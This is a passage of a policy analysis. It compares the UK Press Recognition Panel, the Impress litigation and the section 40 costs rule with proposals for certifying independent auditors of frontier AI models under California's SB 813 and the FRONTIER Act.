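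A Privy Council committee recommended rejecting the petition on 8 October. The High Court quoted the committee's reasons in *Press Standards Board of Finance Ltd v Secretary of State for Culture* (2013). Under the PressBoF charter, the industry would have funded the recogniser and played a significant part in appointing its members. The charter also did not make arbitration a condition of recognition, although the costs incentive depended on it. The committee further objected that nothing in the charter would stop "the Government alone amending the charter in the future". It therefore offered less protection against political interference, which the publishers had warned about, than the charter they opposed.

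The committee found that the PressBoF charter had the industry's support but lacked credibility with the public. However, the committee had poor evidence of the public's view. Inforrm (2013) reported 19,400 responses, of which about 19,000 came largely from a campaign by Hacked Off, which campaigns for victims of press abuse. The publishers' campaign produced 136. These figures reflect how well each side organised letters and are little guide to what most people thought.

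According to the committee's decision, government policy was that any solution must be credible to the public and supported by the press. The PressBoF charter had failed the first requirement, and the cross-party Charter failed the second because it lacked the support of most large publishers.

PressBoF asked the High Court to stop the Privy Council from considering the cross-party Charter. The judges heard the case on 30 October 2013, a few hours before the Privy Council met, and refused. PressBoF complained only about the procedure, saying that nobody had told it the criteria or given it a chance to answer the committee's concerns. Lord Justice Richards replied that the issues had been well known since the Leveson Inquiry, and that nothing PressBoF added could have changed the result.

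Inforrm's *PressBoF refused permission to bring fanciful appeal on Royal Charter* (2014) reports that the Court of Appeal ended the case on 1 May 2014. Lord Justice Maurice Kay found the process "not unfair or even arguably unfair", but added that he was not judging the merits of the two charters. In 2017, publishers also failed to overturn the recognition of Impress. The courts in the PressBoF case did not decide whether a chartered recogniser amounts to state regulation.

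### The publishers' case against the Charter

Lord Black of Brentwood, who chaired PressBoF, has continued to describe the scheme as state regulation. In a speech reproduced on his website (Guy Black, 2024), he told the House of Lords that it amounted to "Join a state-backed regulator or we will close you down". This objection rests on several claims about what recognition is, what later politicians might do with it and how the Charter came about.

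The broadest claim is that any recogniser created by the state makes the regulator beneath it an arm of the state. Leveson replied that a recognised regulator would deal with the recogniser only when its recognition came up for review. He also noted that several British publishers belonged to Ireland's press council, which operates under a statute. One of them, Northern & Shell, had left the PCC. PressBoF's petition is also evidence against the claim, because it asked the Crown to establish a recogniser. After the High Court ruling, DCMS's *Our statement on High Court decision to reject injunction bid* said that the industry and the government both considered a Royal Charter the best framework.

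Publishers could answer that they proposed a charter only as the lesser evil. Their narrower complaint that an Approved Regulator is "state-backed" would still be fair, because politicians wrote the criteria and planned to give legal advantages to publishers whose regulator met them. But this does not mean that the state controls the regulator, since the panel cannot give it orders and no politician decides whether it meets the criteria.

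Much of Black's anger was about compulsion. His speech attacked section 40, the costs rule that would have penalised publishers for not joining a recognised regulator. Parliament repealed it that year. An industry could accept a recogniser and still object to such a penalty.

Paul Wragg, a professor of media law, argues that the press can be free even when regulation is compulsory. His 2020 book *A Free and Regulated Press*, listed in the University of Leeds' *Professor Paul Wragg tackles press malpractice in Press Recognition Panel report*, defends "coercive independent press regulation". On that view, publishers objecting to a regulator would have to show that it was not independent, as well as that the state pushed them to join.

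Publishers also warned that politicians could tighten the criteria later. Leveson was unconvinced. He thought the previous 50 years showed that Parliament wanted to avoid regulating the press, and he pointed out that ministers would need a new Act to tighten the law, just as they would need one to regulate the press if no press law existed. He also suggested giving the government a legal duty to uphold press freedom. Ministers took the danger more seriously and used the lock to address it. In an oral statement to Parliament, the UK government warned that nobody could make promises on behalf of future politicians.

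The publishers were right that a majority in Parliament can remove the lock, but their warning has proved a poor prediction, because politicians did the most damage to the scheme by abandoning it. In its *Annual report on the recognition system* (2025), the Press Recognition Panel complains that successive governments failed to bring in the law that would have made the system work. The parties had protected the recogniser with a two-thirds vote but put the main incentive for joining the scheme in an ordinary Act, which ministers could ignore and Parliament could repeal by simple majority.

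The publishers' last complaint was that the political parties agreed the Charter without them. Cameron said the text had benefited from "hundreds of hours" of negotiations with victims' representatives, the parties and the press. Inforrm's *Court rejects PressBoF's application for a Royal Charter injunction* (2013) reports that the government's barrister cited Black's own witness statement as evidence of extensive discussions with the press before publication.

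The parties also made concessions after considering the publishers' charter. The UK government's *Explanatory Note on Amendments to the Final Draft Royal Charter* (2013) describes changes that let an arbitration scheme charge claimants a small fee and let the recogniser excuse local papers from arbitration if it caused them serious financial harm. Another change made clear that a committee including serving editors could draft a regulator's standards code.

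The politicians consulted publishers but settled the final terms among themselves. ARTICLE 19, a free-expression group rather than a publisher, expressed concern in its *Draft Royal Charter on Self-Regulation of the Press* (2013) about how the three biggest parties had drafted the text. Governments often impose rules on companies that dislike them, and consultation is normally enough to make such rules legitimate, so the lack of agreement did not make the Charter improper. It was a serious practical weakness, however, because a voluntary scheme needs companies to join.

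The panel's 2025 report summarises its response to the publishers' objections as "Consider the source", which questions the publishers' motives without answering their argument. The panel's reply is stronger when it points to the appointment rules and the two-thirds vote, because publishers can check those.

### California's agency and the commission it replaced

AI developers could make the same complaints about the official bodies that will choose their auditors, and they would have more grounds for them in California. The Government Operations Agency there answers to the governor, no independent committee picks its decision-makers, and a later legislature can change its powers through an ordinary bill.

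The commission that legislators dropped from SB 813 would have been only slightly more independent. A California State Assembly analysis from 1 July 2026 describes a body of seven members serving renewable four-year terms. The governor would have appointed five: one representative each of a larger AI business, a smaller AI business, civil society and workers, plus an academic with experience in AI safety. The other two seats would have gone to the Attorney General and the president of the state's accountancy board, or their deputies.

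Encode, an advocacy group, said it would support the bill if legislators could make a meaningful share of the appointments to the commission, so that no branch of government had undue influence. The bill's author agreed to give one appointment each to the Speaker of the Assembly and the Senate Rules Committee. Dividing control among politicians in this way would have made it harder for a governor to fill the commission with allies. The Press Recognition Panel's rules are meant to keep politicians out of the choice altogether.

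The California Chamber of Commerce argued instead that seven people could not have the expertise to set standards for AI in fields as different as healthcare and finance. It also complained that the bill did not specify whether the commission had to follow the state's usual rulemaking procedures, which include public comment and review by the courts.

| Safeguard | Press Recognition Panel | Commission dropped from SB 813 | Agency under SB 813 as passed |
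|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the decision-makers | An independent committee at first, and now the board, with an outside check | Mostly the governor, with two appointments later offered to legislators | The agency answers to the governor |
| Industry's role | Barred from the board | Two of seven seats | Advisory working groups |
| Politicians' role | Ministers and sitting MPs barred from the board | A seat for the Attorney General or a deputy | The governor oversees the agency |
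| How to change the rules | Two-thirds of each House and a unanimous board | An ordinary bill | An ordinary bill |

Rules like the Charter's would have disqualified both business representatives and the Attorney General. But the commission needed some members who understood AI systems, because it would have written the standards for testing them. The press recogniser can exclude editors because it never has to judge journalism. An AI recogniser could exclude developers only if a certifier made the technical judgements.

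### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

British publishers worried about what a future government might do, while American AI developers can point to a dispute that has already happened. The Pentagon designated Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, as a supply-chain risk. According to TNW's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026), Anthropic had sought assurances that nobody would use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government had refused to accept any restrictions.

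The courts have disagreed about whether this was an abuse of power. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer describes the rulings in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

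This is good evidence that a government will use an official designation against a developer during a policy disagreement. The evidence that the government acted in bad faith is weaker, since one court found retaliation and another accepted a security reason. Neither case was about auditing. The Pentagon was also a customer with an interest in how the developer's product behaved, whereas an official who licenses auditors has no direct power over developers.

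Under the FRONTIER Act, an Under Secretary who wanted to punish a very large developer could still threaten the licence of the IVO it used. The developer would then have to find another, perhaps at short notice. California's agency could do much less harm, because audits there are voluntary. The risk of political leverage grows with the value of the credential, so a government that makes audits compulsory has more reason to keep ministers or governors out of auditor licensing.

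Britain could set up a recogniser for AI auditors with a new Royal Charter. American legislators cannot use one, but they could copy the charter's appointment rules. A law could have an independent committee choose the recogniser's board, bar serving politicians and developers' staff from it, and let only the board remove a member. A later legislature could repeal these rules, but until then a governor or president could not get a different decision simply by replacing the person responsible.

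The 29 press criteria are part of the Charter, so changing one requires two-thirds votes and a unanimous board. Methods of testing AI models change too quickly for audit standards to be this hard to amend. An AI charter could require the same votes to change its rules on appointments, dismissals and the limits of the recogniser's powers, and leave the detailed standards for auditors to the certifier.

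## Writing the criteria and judging an applicant

The Press Recognition Panel must recognise any press regulator that meets the criteria in the *Royal Charter on Self-Regulation of the Press*. This protects applicants, because the panel cannot demand extra concessions from a regulator it dislikes. But the panel also cannot make up for anything the criteria omit. For example, they set no minimum size for a regulator's membership, so the panel recognised Impress even though no large newspaper had joined it.

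Criteria for AI auditors would be harder to write, because an auditor could have excellent rules and still miss a dangerous ability in a model.

### What the 29 criteria test

The Charter numbers its criteria from 1 to 23 but includes six more with letters (8A to 8D, 12A and 19A), which makes 29. Both figures refer to the same list. The panel's 2016 announcement, quoted in iMediaEthics' *New UK press regulator IMPRESS gets OK from Press Recognition Panel*, referred to "all 29 criteria (numbered 1 to 23)", while the High Court counted 23 a year later.

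| Subject | Criteria | Number | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent board | 1–5 | 5 | An independent panel nominates the members; most are independent of the press, and none is a serving editor or MP |
| Funding | 6 | 1 | The industry and the board agree a budget for four or five years |
| Standards code and advice | 7, 8, 8A–8D | 6 | The board adopts a code covering conduct, privacy and accuracy, and runs a whistleblowing hotline |
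| Complaints | 9–12, 12A, 13–16 | 9 | Complaining is free, editors do not decide cases, and the board can order corrections |
| Investigations and fines | 17–19, 19A | 4 | The board can investigate on its own initiative and fine members, but cannot block publication |
| Records | 20, 21 | 2 | The regulator publishes each title's compliance record |
| Arbitration | 22 | 1 | People with legal claims get a cheap alternative to court |
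| Membership | 23 | 1 | Any publisher can join on fair terms |

Most of these criteria test what powers a regulator has, and give little indication of how well it uses them. Criterion 19, for example, requires a power to fine members. According to the Press Recognition Panel's *Cyclical review of the recognition of IMPRESS under the Royal Charter* (2025), Impress had not fined anyone by April 2025, more than eight years after it was recognised. The panel decided that Impress met the criterion because it had the power and said it would use it in an appropriate case. That is a sensible test for a new regulator, but it gives little assurance about an established one. Impress may have had no case that deserved a fine, or it may have been too lenient, and it would meet criterion 19 either way.

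Other criteria depend on words such as "adequate" and "appropriate". The panel has published indicators to explain some of them. One indicator is whether a regulator decides complaints quickly enough to be effective, which the panel can judge only by looking at real cases.

### How Impress won recognition

Impress announced its first board in December 2014. Its chief executive wrote in LSE's *That feeling when you are held accountable* (2016) that the panel took nine months to assess Impress's application and consulted the public three times. The panel had already set out how it interpreted some of the criteria. According to the News Media Association's *PRP Defers IMPRESS Recognition Decision*, the panel postponed its decision so that people had another 20 working days to comment on the application in light of those interpretations.

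The board decided on 25 October 2016 at a public meeting, which thousands of people watched online. Wiggin (2017), a law firm, reports that the panel published its reasons on 21 November along with the documents it had considered. This openness slowed the decision and gave opponents a full record to challenge in court.

### The publishers' legal challenge

The News Media Association, which represents British news publishers, asked the High Court to quash the recognition. In *News Media Association v Press Recognition Panel*, two judges rejected all six of the association's arguments on 12 October 2017.

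The association mainly argued that a body could not be a self-regulator for the press unless a substantial part of the press supported it. At the time, Impress regulated 22 publishers with 37 publications between them, while IPSO covered about 2,600 titles.

The judges found no such requirement in the Charter. Its drafters had stated a minimum where they wanted one, such as the "substantial majority" of independent people on the panel that nominates a regulator's board. The association's lawyers had described the threshold in several ways, which suggested to the judges that nobody had agreed on one. Leveson had considered requiring a regulator to cover more than half the industry, but saw that a few big publishers could then decide which regulator went forward.

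The judges also thought a threshold would defeat the purpose of the scheme. Recognition was meant to attract members, so a new regulator could reasonably start small. If large publishers could block recognition by staying away, they could also block the legal incentives intended to bring them in.

Two of the association's arguments concerned Impress's funding. Most of it came indirectly from a family trust of Max Mosley, a campaigner for tighter press regulation. The judges held that a regulator's members had to agree to its funding but did not have to provide it. They also found that the panel had carefully examined the safeguards against Mosley's influence.

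The association also questioned the impartiality of a board member, Martin Hickman, who had co-written a book highly critical of the publisher News International. The Charter requires board members to be impartial "in the view of the appointment panel", which nominates the regulator's board. The judges therefore held that the Press Recognition Panel only had to satisfy itself that Impress's appointment panel was fit to make that judgement. This keeps the recogniser out of arguments about individuals, but it also makes the recogniser rely heavily on a body the applicant set up.

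The remaining arguments were about the standards code. Impress had adopted the newspaper industry's Editors' Code while it wrote its own, and the association said that the panel could not assess a regulator by a code it planned to replace. The judges replied that, under the Charter, a new regulator was expected to begin with the Editors' Code. The panel could examine the new code later and open a special review if that code fell short. The association also wanted a serving editor on Impress's code committee, but the committee already had one, and under the Charter it "may" include editors but does not have to.

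The judges decided whether the panel had read the Charter correctly and acted rationally, not whether Impress was a good regulator. No higher court tested their reasoning. *Fight on over decision to approve press regulator Impress under Royal Charter* (Tobitt, 2018) reported that the Court of Appeal had agreed to hear the case. *Newspaper publishers drop legal challenge over recognition of press regulator Impress* (Mayhew, 2019) reported that the association dropped it in January 2019, two days before the hearing. The association saw no point in continuing because the government had promised to repeal section 40, the costs rule.

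### Reviewing Impress

The panel has used the same process for all three of its regular reviews of Impress. Impress submits evidence, mainly about what has changed, and the panel invites comments from the public and from Impress's members. Staff visit twice to read complaint files. The board then questions Impress's representatives and decides on each criterion in turn.

Reading the complaint files is the most useful part of the review, because it shows staff how Impress treats real complaints. At the third review, in April 2025, the board discussed a failure in Impress's handling of a complaint about Derby News and accepted Impress's account of what it had done since. The board also learned that a member of the public had emailed to accuse Impress of breaching the criteria. Nobody had yet examined the evidence, so the board finished the review and agreed that it could open a special review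 if the allegations proved correct.

The Press Recognition Panel announced in June 2025 that Impress had again met all 29 criteria. The next review will start in November 2028, according to the panel's *Third Cyclical Review Confirms Impress Continues to Meet Charter Criteria*.

The panel can withdraw recognition if a regulator no longer meets the criteria, or if the panel lacks the information to tell whether it does. A regulator therefore cannot protect itself by withholding evidence. An AI scheme should copy this rule, because auditors will often have confidentiality agreements with developers that give them a reason to say little.

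Public consultation has been less effective now that the large publishers have stopped contesting the scheme. In late 2025 the Press Recognition Panel consulted on how the criteria apply to online and AI-generated content. Its *Decision on guidance on the Royal Charter* records one response, from Impress. A recogniser that hears mostly from the body it oversees could easily come to share that body's views, even if its appointments are beyond reproach.

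### Whether a small regulator deserves recognition

After losing in the High Court in 2017, the News Media Association said that no significant publisher had joined Impress and that none would (*NMA Responds to High Court Judgement on Judicial Review*). That prediction has held up well. The Charter requires the Press Recognition Panel to tell Parliament every year if the system does not cover all significant publishers. The panel did so in February 2025, but the Charter does not oblige Parliament or ministers to respond.

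The judges were right to reject a minimum size, because it would have let the companies most in need of oversight block a regulator's recognition by refusing to join it. But the association had a point about the limits of what recognition proves. Impress has never had to investigate a national newspaper determined to resist, so its reviews are poor evidence of how it would cope with one.

Recognising one small regulator also met a legal condition for applying section 40 to publishers across the industry, although a minister still had to bring the section into force. An AI scheme could avoid this by certifying a small auditor on its merits but requiring developers to hire certified auditors only once there were enough of them to do the work. The FRONTIER Act partly does this, since its duty to hire an IVO applies only after the government has licensed one with spare capacity. But one IVO with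 room for one client may not be enough when several developers need audits at the same time.

### Criteria for AI auditors

California's SB 813 contains the nearest thing to a statutory list of criteria for AI auditors. The text published by GovBuddy requires the Government Operations Agency to consider at least four factors before it designates an IVO:

- whether the applicant can assess the risks of an AI system and choose suitable ways to measure them;
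- whether it has staff with enough technical expertise;
- whether it identifies and manages conflicts of interest;
- whether it is independent of the companies it assesses.

These factors do not cover access to a developer's unreleased models and internal records, or whether the applicant has enough money to finish an audit, both of which matter for an auditor of frontier models. They also omit cybersecurity, although an IVO can lose its designation if its cybersecurity is poor. The agency can add criteria, and should add these three.

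Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can give. At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. AAL-2 requires more access to confidential information, less trust in the company's statements and a broader review of the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, which nobody can yet do.

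A certifier could combine SB 813's factors for assessing auditors with the levels for grading audits by stating the highest level at which each auditor is competent to work. Brundage and colleagues suggest something similar, an accreditation programme with tiers and endorsements for particular specialties. A regulator would learn much more from this than from a single pass or fail, since few organisations are equally good at testing for biological risks, inspecting computer security and judging how managers make decisions.

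International standards could supply some of the detail. ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for testing laboratories, requires a laboratory to validate its methods and, where possible, compare its results with other laboratories' results. AI auditors could likewise test the same model separately and compare their findings. ISO/IEC 17020 suits reviews of a company's safety practices because it covers inspection bodies, whose work depends more on professional judgement. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, is the only one of the three written specifically for AI. It covers bodies that certify organisations' AI management systems, but those certificates do not show whether a particular model is dangerous.

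### The objection that no audit standards exist

Business groups have argued that AI auditing is too immature for rules like these. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) quotes a letter that the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups wrote against AB 1405, the bill to register AI auditors. The letter called the field "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked comprehensive standards for audits, rules of professional conduct and the resources for complex work. The Business Software Alliance made almost the same complaint in 2025.

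The committee's analyst treated this as an argument for setting up a framework. The letter said that auditors should be certified and held to professional standards, and the analyst concluded that the main obstacle to independent audits was the lack of any system for deciding who may do them and by what rules. TechEquity Action, an advocacy group, similarly replied that registration would help create standard practices and a profession to follow them, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025).

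Not every developer shares the trade groups' view. The Assembly committee's analysis describes a June 2026 proposal from Anthropic to make independent evaluation compulsory. The proposal also called on governments to publish standards for evaluators and explore licensing them.

The trade groups are right about the state of the field. This is a good reason not to give an audit too much legal weight, because a court or minister could mistake a clean report for proof of safety. It is a weaker reason to delay certification, since people can hardly write good audit standards without experience of audits. Until there are agreed standards, a certifier could require auditors to publish their methods so that other experts can criticise them. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US federal agency, recommended this in 2024 for auditors working without such standards.

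Impress is a partial precedent for starting with temporary standards. It won recognition with a borrowed code, the Editors' Code, and began using its own nine months later. But the Editors' Code was well established, and AI auditors have no equally settled standards for catastrophic risks to borrow. A certifier would have to start with weaker standards and revise them sooner.

### A small evaluator applies

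Suppose a non-profit with 12 staff checks whether AI models could help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. It wants to audit frontier developers, so it applies to a certifier, which scores it from 0 to 3 on five tests. The details and scores are invented.

| Test | What the certifier finds | Score | What it still has to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | The evaluator detects 7 of 10 dangerous abilities hidden in a practice model | 2 | Whether 7 is enough, and whether real dangers resemble the hidden ones |
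| Access | One developer has let it test an unreleased model, under a contract that lets the developer veto publication | 1 | How much access it needs to support its conclusions |
| Conflicts | Nobody owns shares in a developer, but one of its three biologists left one eight months ago | 2 | Whether keeping her off that developer's audits is enough |
| Security | Hired hackers fail to break in during a two-week test, but it has no secure room | 1 | Whether it could keep out a foreign intelligence service |
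| Funding | It has money for 18 months, 70% of it from one foundation | 1 | Whether the foundation could influence its findings |

The competence test produces the most precise number, but the pass mark is arbitrary. No long record links scores on practice models to success in real audits, so the certifier cannot show that an auditor who finds seven hidden abilities is safe to rely on and one who finds six is not. Comparing applicants with one another helps the certifier spot the weakest, but if every auditor misses the same three abilities, it will not reveal how serious that is.

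An applicant's access depends mostly on developers. Brundage and colleagues report that developers usually grant access through individual contracts, whose terms are rarely public, and can influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what the assessor publishes. A new evaluator may be unable to get access without a certificate, so the certifier should not require a long record of access. It could instead require the evaluator to refuse contracts that let a developer suppress its findings. Anthropic's proposal is similar and would let evaluators publish almost anything except confidential information.

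The conflict test involves a trade-off between independence and expertise. The 2025 version of AB 1405 would have barred an auditor from auditing a company that had employed it in the previous 12 months. Such a rule is easy to apply, but many of the people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that build them. The High Court accepted that Impress could deal with conflicts by having board members step aside. A small evaluator can't do that as easily, because if it has only three biologists and one steps aside, it might do a worse audit.

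The certifier can reduce the security problem without solving it. If the evaluator works only on developers' premises and takes no confidential files away, a break-in at its own office would expose much less. Improving the funding score would need a longer-term change, such as a wider range of donors.

The scores add up to 7 out of 15, but the total is of little use. Strong technical work cannot compensate for leaking a model's weights, so an applicant should have to reach a minimum on every test. The Press Recognition Panel likewise requires a regulator to meet all of its criteria.

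A reasonable certifier could approve this evaluator for biological and cyber tests at AAL-1 if the evaluator works on developers' premises and drops the publication veto from its contracts. It should not approve the evaluator to audit a whole company. The evaluator could still contribute its specialist tests to an audit led by a larger organisation, as Brundage and colleagues also suggest.

Another certifier might refuse certification on the same facts. The certifier should therefore publish its minimum scores in advance and give written reasons for each decision. The recogniser would check that the certifier had people capable of making these judgements, followed its own rules and treated similar applicants alike. It would not score the evaluator again.

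### How often to review auditors

The first assessment of Impress took nine months. That timetable is far too slow for AI, because a method for testing models could be out of date by the end. Brundage and colleagues want regular in-depth assessments, extra reviews after major releases or serious incidents, and automatic monitoring of whatever changes fastest.

An earlier version of California's SB 813 required the proposed commission to review its standards and criteria at least once a year. Legislators changed this to the vaguer "regularly" so that the commission would not always be reviewing something. The IVOs will describe their methods in annual reports, but the agency does not have to test whether those methods still work.

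An AI scheme could set a different interval for each kind of check. A certifier's appointments and finances change slowly, so the recogniser could review them every two or three years, as the Press Recognition Panel does with Impress. The certifier should check auditors' conflicts and security every year. It should retest their methods at least every six months, and sooner if a new type of model appears or an auditor misses a serious danger. Six months is a judgement, but it matches the minimum interval for IVO reports in the FRONTIER Act and would stop auditors from relying for years on tests designed for older models.

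Full reviews every six months would overwhelm a 12-person evaluator. Instead, the check could have every auditor test a new practice model over a few days. An auditor that did badly would lose approval for that kind of test until it improved, but could continue its other work.

The certifier would also need to act faster than the Press Recognition Panel can. The panel may open a special review only in exceptional circumstances and where there is a significant public interest, and it must give three months' notice before withdrawing recognition. Those limits protect a press regulator from harassment, but an AI auditor whose method had stopped working could approve several new models during the same notice period. The certifier should be able to suspend an auditor's approval for a particular test at once and hear the appeal afterwards.

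## The section 40 costs rule and why it never took effect

Parliament meant section 40 of the Crime and Courts Act 2013 to bring the big newspapers into a recognised regulator such as Impress. The section would have cut the legal bills of publishers that belonged to an Approved Regulator and raised the bills of most that did not. No minister ever brought the section into force, and Parliament repealed it in 2024.

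### Both halves of the rule

In England and Wales, the loser of a civil case normally pays most of the winner's legal costs as well as its own. Judges have some discretion and can, for example, refuse costs to a winner who unreasonably turned down mediation. In libel and privacy cases, the lawyers' bills often exceed the damages. The risk of paying the other side's bills can lead a person of modest means to drop a good claim against a newspaper, or a small newspaper to withdraw a true story challenged by a rich claimant.

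Section 40 would have changed this rule for claims against news publishers over libel, slander, breach of confidence, misuse of private information, malicious falsehood and harassment. Under the original text of the *Crime and Courts Act 2013*, a judge could not have made a member of an Approved Regulator pay the claimant's costs, even if the member lost. Approved Regulators have to offer cheap arbitration, so a claimant who insisted on going to court would have paid their own costs.

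The other half of the section would have penalised publishers that could reasonably have joined an Approved Regulator but had not. The judge would have had to make them pay the claimant's legal costs as well as their own, even if they won. The justification was that these publishers had left the claimant with no cheap alternative to court.

The judge could depart from either half of the rule if arbitration could not have resolved the dispute, or if a different result was "just and equitable in all the circumstances of the case". A publisher that had not joined got the same protection as a member if it had been unable to join for reasons beyond its control, or if joining would have been unreasonable.

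Public debate often left out the exceptions. The News Media Association's *Media Bill* (2024), a briefing for MPs, said that publishers would have to pay both sides' costs whether they won or lost, and did not mention that a judge could decide otherwise. Nobody knows how much difference the exceptions would have made, because no judge ever applied them. A judge might well have refused to make a newspaper pay for a hopeless claim brought to bully it. But judges could hardly have applied the "just and equitable" exception to every publisher that won its case, since the penalty would then have added nothing to the ordinary rule that the loser pays.

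5RB, a set of barristers specialising in media law, pointed out that section 40 did not cover claims under data protection law, although people could by then win damages under that law for distress alone. A claimant might have sued that way to get round a member's protection.

### What joining would have been worth

Suppose a businessman sues a newspaper publisher for libel. The publisher will spend £300,000 (*P*), the claimant will spend £400,000 (*C*), and the publisher has a 60% chance of winning (*w*). All the figures are invented. To keep the sums simple, the example assumes that the case goes to judgment, that the winner under the ordinary rule recovers all its costs, and that no exception applies. It leaves out damages because a losing publisher has to pay them whether or not it is a member.

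| | Ordinary rule | Member under section 40 | Non-member under section 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher pays if it wins | £0 | £0 | £700,000 |
| Publisher pays if it loses | £700,000 | £300,000 | £700,000 |
| Publisher's expected bill | £280,000 | £120,000 | £700,000 |
| Claimant's expected bill | £420,000 | £580,000 | £0 |

A member that wins recovers its costs from the claimant as usual, because section 40 only barred orders against members. A member that loses pays its own lawyers and nobody else's. Its expected bill is therefore (1 − *w*) × *P*, or £120,000. A non-member pays *P* + *C*, or £700,000, whatever happens. The difference between the two is the value of membership in a single case:

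*C* + *wP* = £400,000 + (0.6 × £300,000) = £580,000

The exceptions would have reduced this advantage. If judges applied an exception in a quarter of cases and returned to the ordinary costs rule for members and non-members alike, the average advantage would fall to £435,000 per case. A publisher that expected one such case every two years would then gain £217,500 a year by joining.

Against this the publisher has to set the yearly cost of membership (*M*). That includes the subscription, the extra claims that people would bring once they had cheap arbitration, and whatever value the publisher puts on staying out of a scheme it objects to. It also has to consider whether section 40 will ever apply. If *q* is the chance that the section is in force, *n* the number of cases a year and *e* the share in which a judge applies an exception, joining pays when:

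*q* × *n* × (1 − *e*) × (*C* + *wP*) > *M*

If membership costs this publisher £100,000 a year, it should join only if it thinks the chance that section 40 will be in force is above 46%. At a 10% chance, the expected gain from joining is £21,750 a year, so the publisher should stay out. The formula probably understates the pressure on outsiders, because more people would sue a non-member once they had little to lose. But those extra claims make no difference if there is no chance that section 40 will be in force.

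### Exemplary damages

One penalty for publishers outside the recognised system did come into force. Courts can order them to pay exemplary damages, which are awarded on top of compensation to punish a defendant. Under section 34 of the current version of the *Crime and Courts Act 2013*, judges cannot award these damages against a member of an Approved Regulator in the cases the section covers, unless the regulator's decision about a penalty was "manifestly irrational".

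A publisher outside an Approved Regulator may have to pay exemplary damages, but only if it deliberately or recklessly showed outrageous disregard for the claimant's rights. The judge must also find that the conduct deserves punishment and that no other remedy would be adequate. When deciding whether to award damages on this basis, the judge considers why the publisher had not joined a regulator. The award cannot exceed the minimum needed to punish.

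The exemplary damages provisions took effect on 3 November 2015, and no large national title has joined an Approved Regulator since. The threat of these damages is too remote to change a publisher's mind, and few executives would pay for membership to insure against a finding that their company had behaved outrageously. In the invented example, if one case in 200 met the test for exemplary damages and cost the publisher an extra £200,000, protection from them would be worth £1,000 a case, compared with £435,000 for protection under section 40.

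### The chilling effect and access to justice

The publishers' best argument is that a non-member would have paid £700,000 in costs whether it won or lost. Under the ordinary rule, a newspaper has more reason to defend an accurate story because it can hope to recover its costs. Under section 40, a non-member could often have saved money by paying the claimant to drop the case. Editors might have avoided stories about people likely to sue, which is what publishers meant by a "chilling effect".

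The penalty was also poorly targeted, because it would have been harshest on the non-members with the strongest defences. Compared with the ordinary rule, section 40 would have added *w* × (*P* + *C*) to a non-member's expected bill, which is £420,000 in the example. With a 95% chance of winning, the addition rises to £665,000. Judges could have used the "just and equitable" exception to correct the worst results, but editors would have had to decide whether to publish long before they knew if it would apply.

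In the industry's own 2016 submission to the government, the News Media Association estimated that section 40 would cost national and local newspapers £100 million a year. That figure makes sense only if publishers stayed outside the recognised system. Local papers had more reason than most to worry, because a single case could ruin a small title. The government counted 198 local newspaper closures between 2005 and 2016.

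The Press Recognition Panel told MPs in December 2023 that smaller publications would have gained most from the section, since they can least afford to defend a malicious claim. The Act also exempted certain very small businesses from the penalty but gave them the protection if they joined a recognised regulator. Many local papers, however, belong to groups far too large to qualify for this exemption.

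Some critics objected more to the pressure to join a recognised regulator than to the legal costs. Wiggin reported that Sir Alan Moses, then chair of IPSO, told publishers that section 40 was "intended to herd you".

Supporters of section 40 were mainly concerned about claimants. On the invented figures, someone with a 90% chance of beating a newspaper in court still faces a 10% chance of a £700,000 bill under the ordinary rule. Most people cannot take that risk. With section 40 in force, they could have used arbitration against a member or sued a non-member with little fear of the costs. The Press Recognition Panel argued that without it, only the wealthiest would be able to get redress, and that any publisher could avoid the penalty by joining a recognised regulator.

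The panel also presented the section as a defence against strategic lawsuits against public participation (SLAPPs), in which a rich claimant sues to exhaust a critic rather than to win. The example supports this for members. If the claimant doubles his spending to £800,000, a newspaper's expected bill under the ordinary rule rises from £280,000 to £440,000, while a member's stays at £120,000. The News Media Association replied that people who bring SLAPPs usually sue individual journalists, whom section 40 did not protect, and that most newspapers would become easier targets because they refused to join. It was right on the first point, but the second would hold only as long as publishers kept refusing to join.

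Claimants did need protection from costs, but Parliament could have protected them with a milder rule. Under one such rule, a non-member publisher that won would have paid its own lawyers but not the claimant's. People with weak cases would still have had to think about their own bills. In the example, membership would have been worth £340,000 a case under this rule, well over half its value under section 40.

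### From enactment to repeal

Like many sections of Acts of Parliament, section 40 could take effect only when ministers decided to bring it into force, a step called commencement. It also could not apply until the Press Recognition Panel had recognised a regulator, which it did on 25 October 2016. A week later, the government opened a public consultation on whether to commence the section.

*Government Response to the Consultation on the Leveson Inquiry and Its Implementation* (2018) reports that 174,730 people and organisations replied directly to the consultation. Of these, 79% wanted section 40 fully repealed and 7% wanted it brought fully into force. Several newspapers had urged their readers to respond. Hacked Off had generated more letters than its opponents in the 2013 dispute over the rival charters, but newspapers could reach far more people.

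The government warned that the figures did not represent the public at large, but the News Media Association later cited them as evidence of what "the British public" thought. The government excluded two petitions with 200,428 signatures from its percentages. This did not distort the result on section 40, because both petitions were about whether to hold the second part of the Leveson Inquiry.

In its 2017 manifesto, the Conservative Party promised to repeal section 40, before the government had published its response to the consultation. It then lost its majority in the general election. The UK Government's *Assessment of Impacts*, prepared for the later repeal, acknowledges that "parliamentary arithmetic" made repeal impossible after that election. Ministers could still leave the section unused without a vote.

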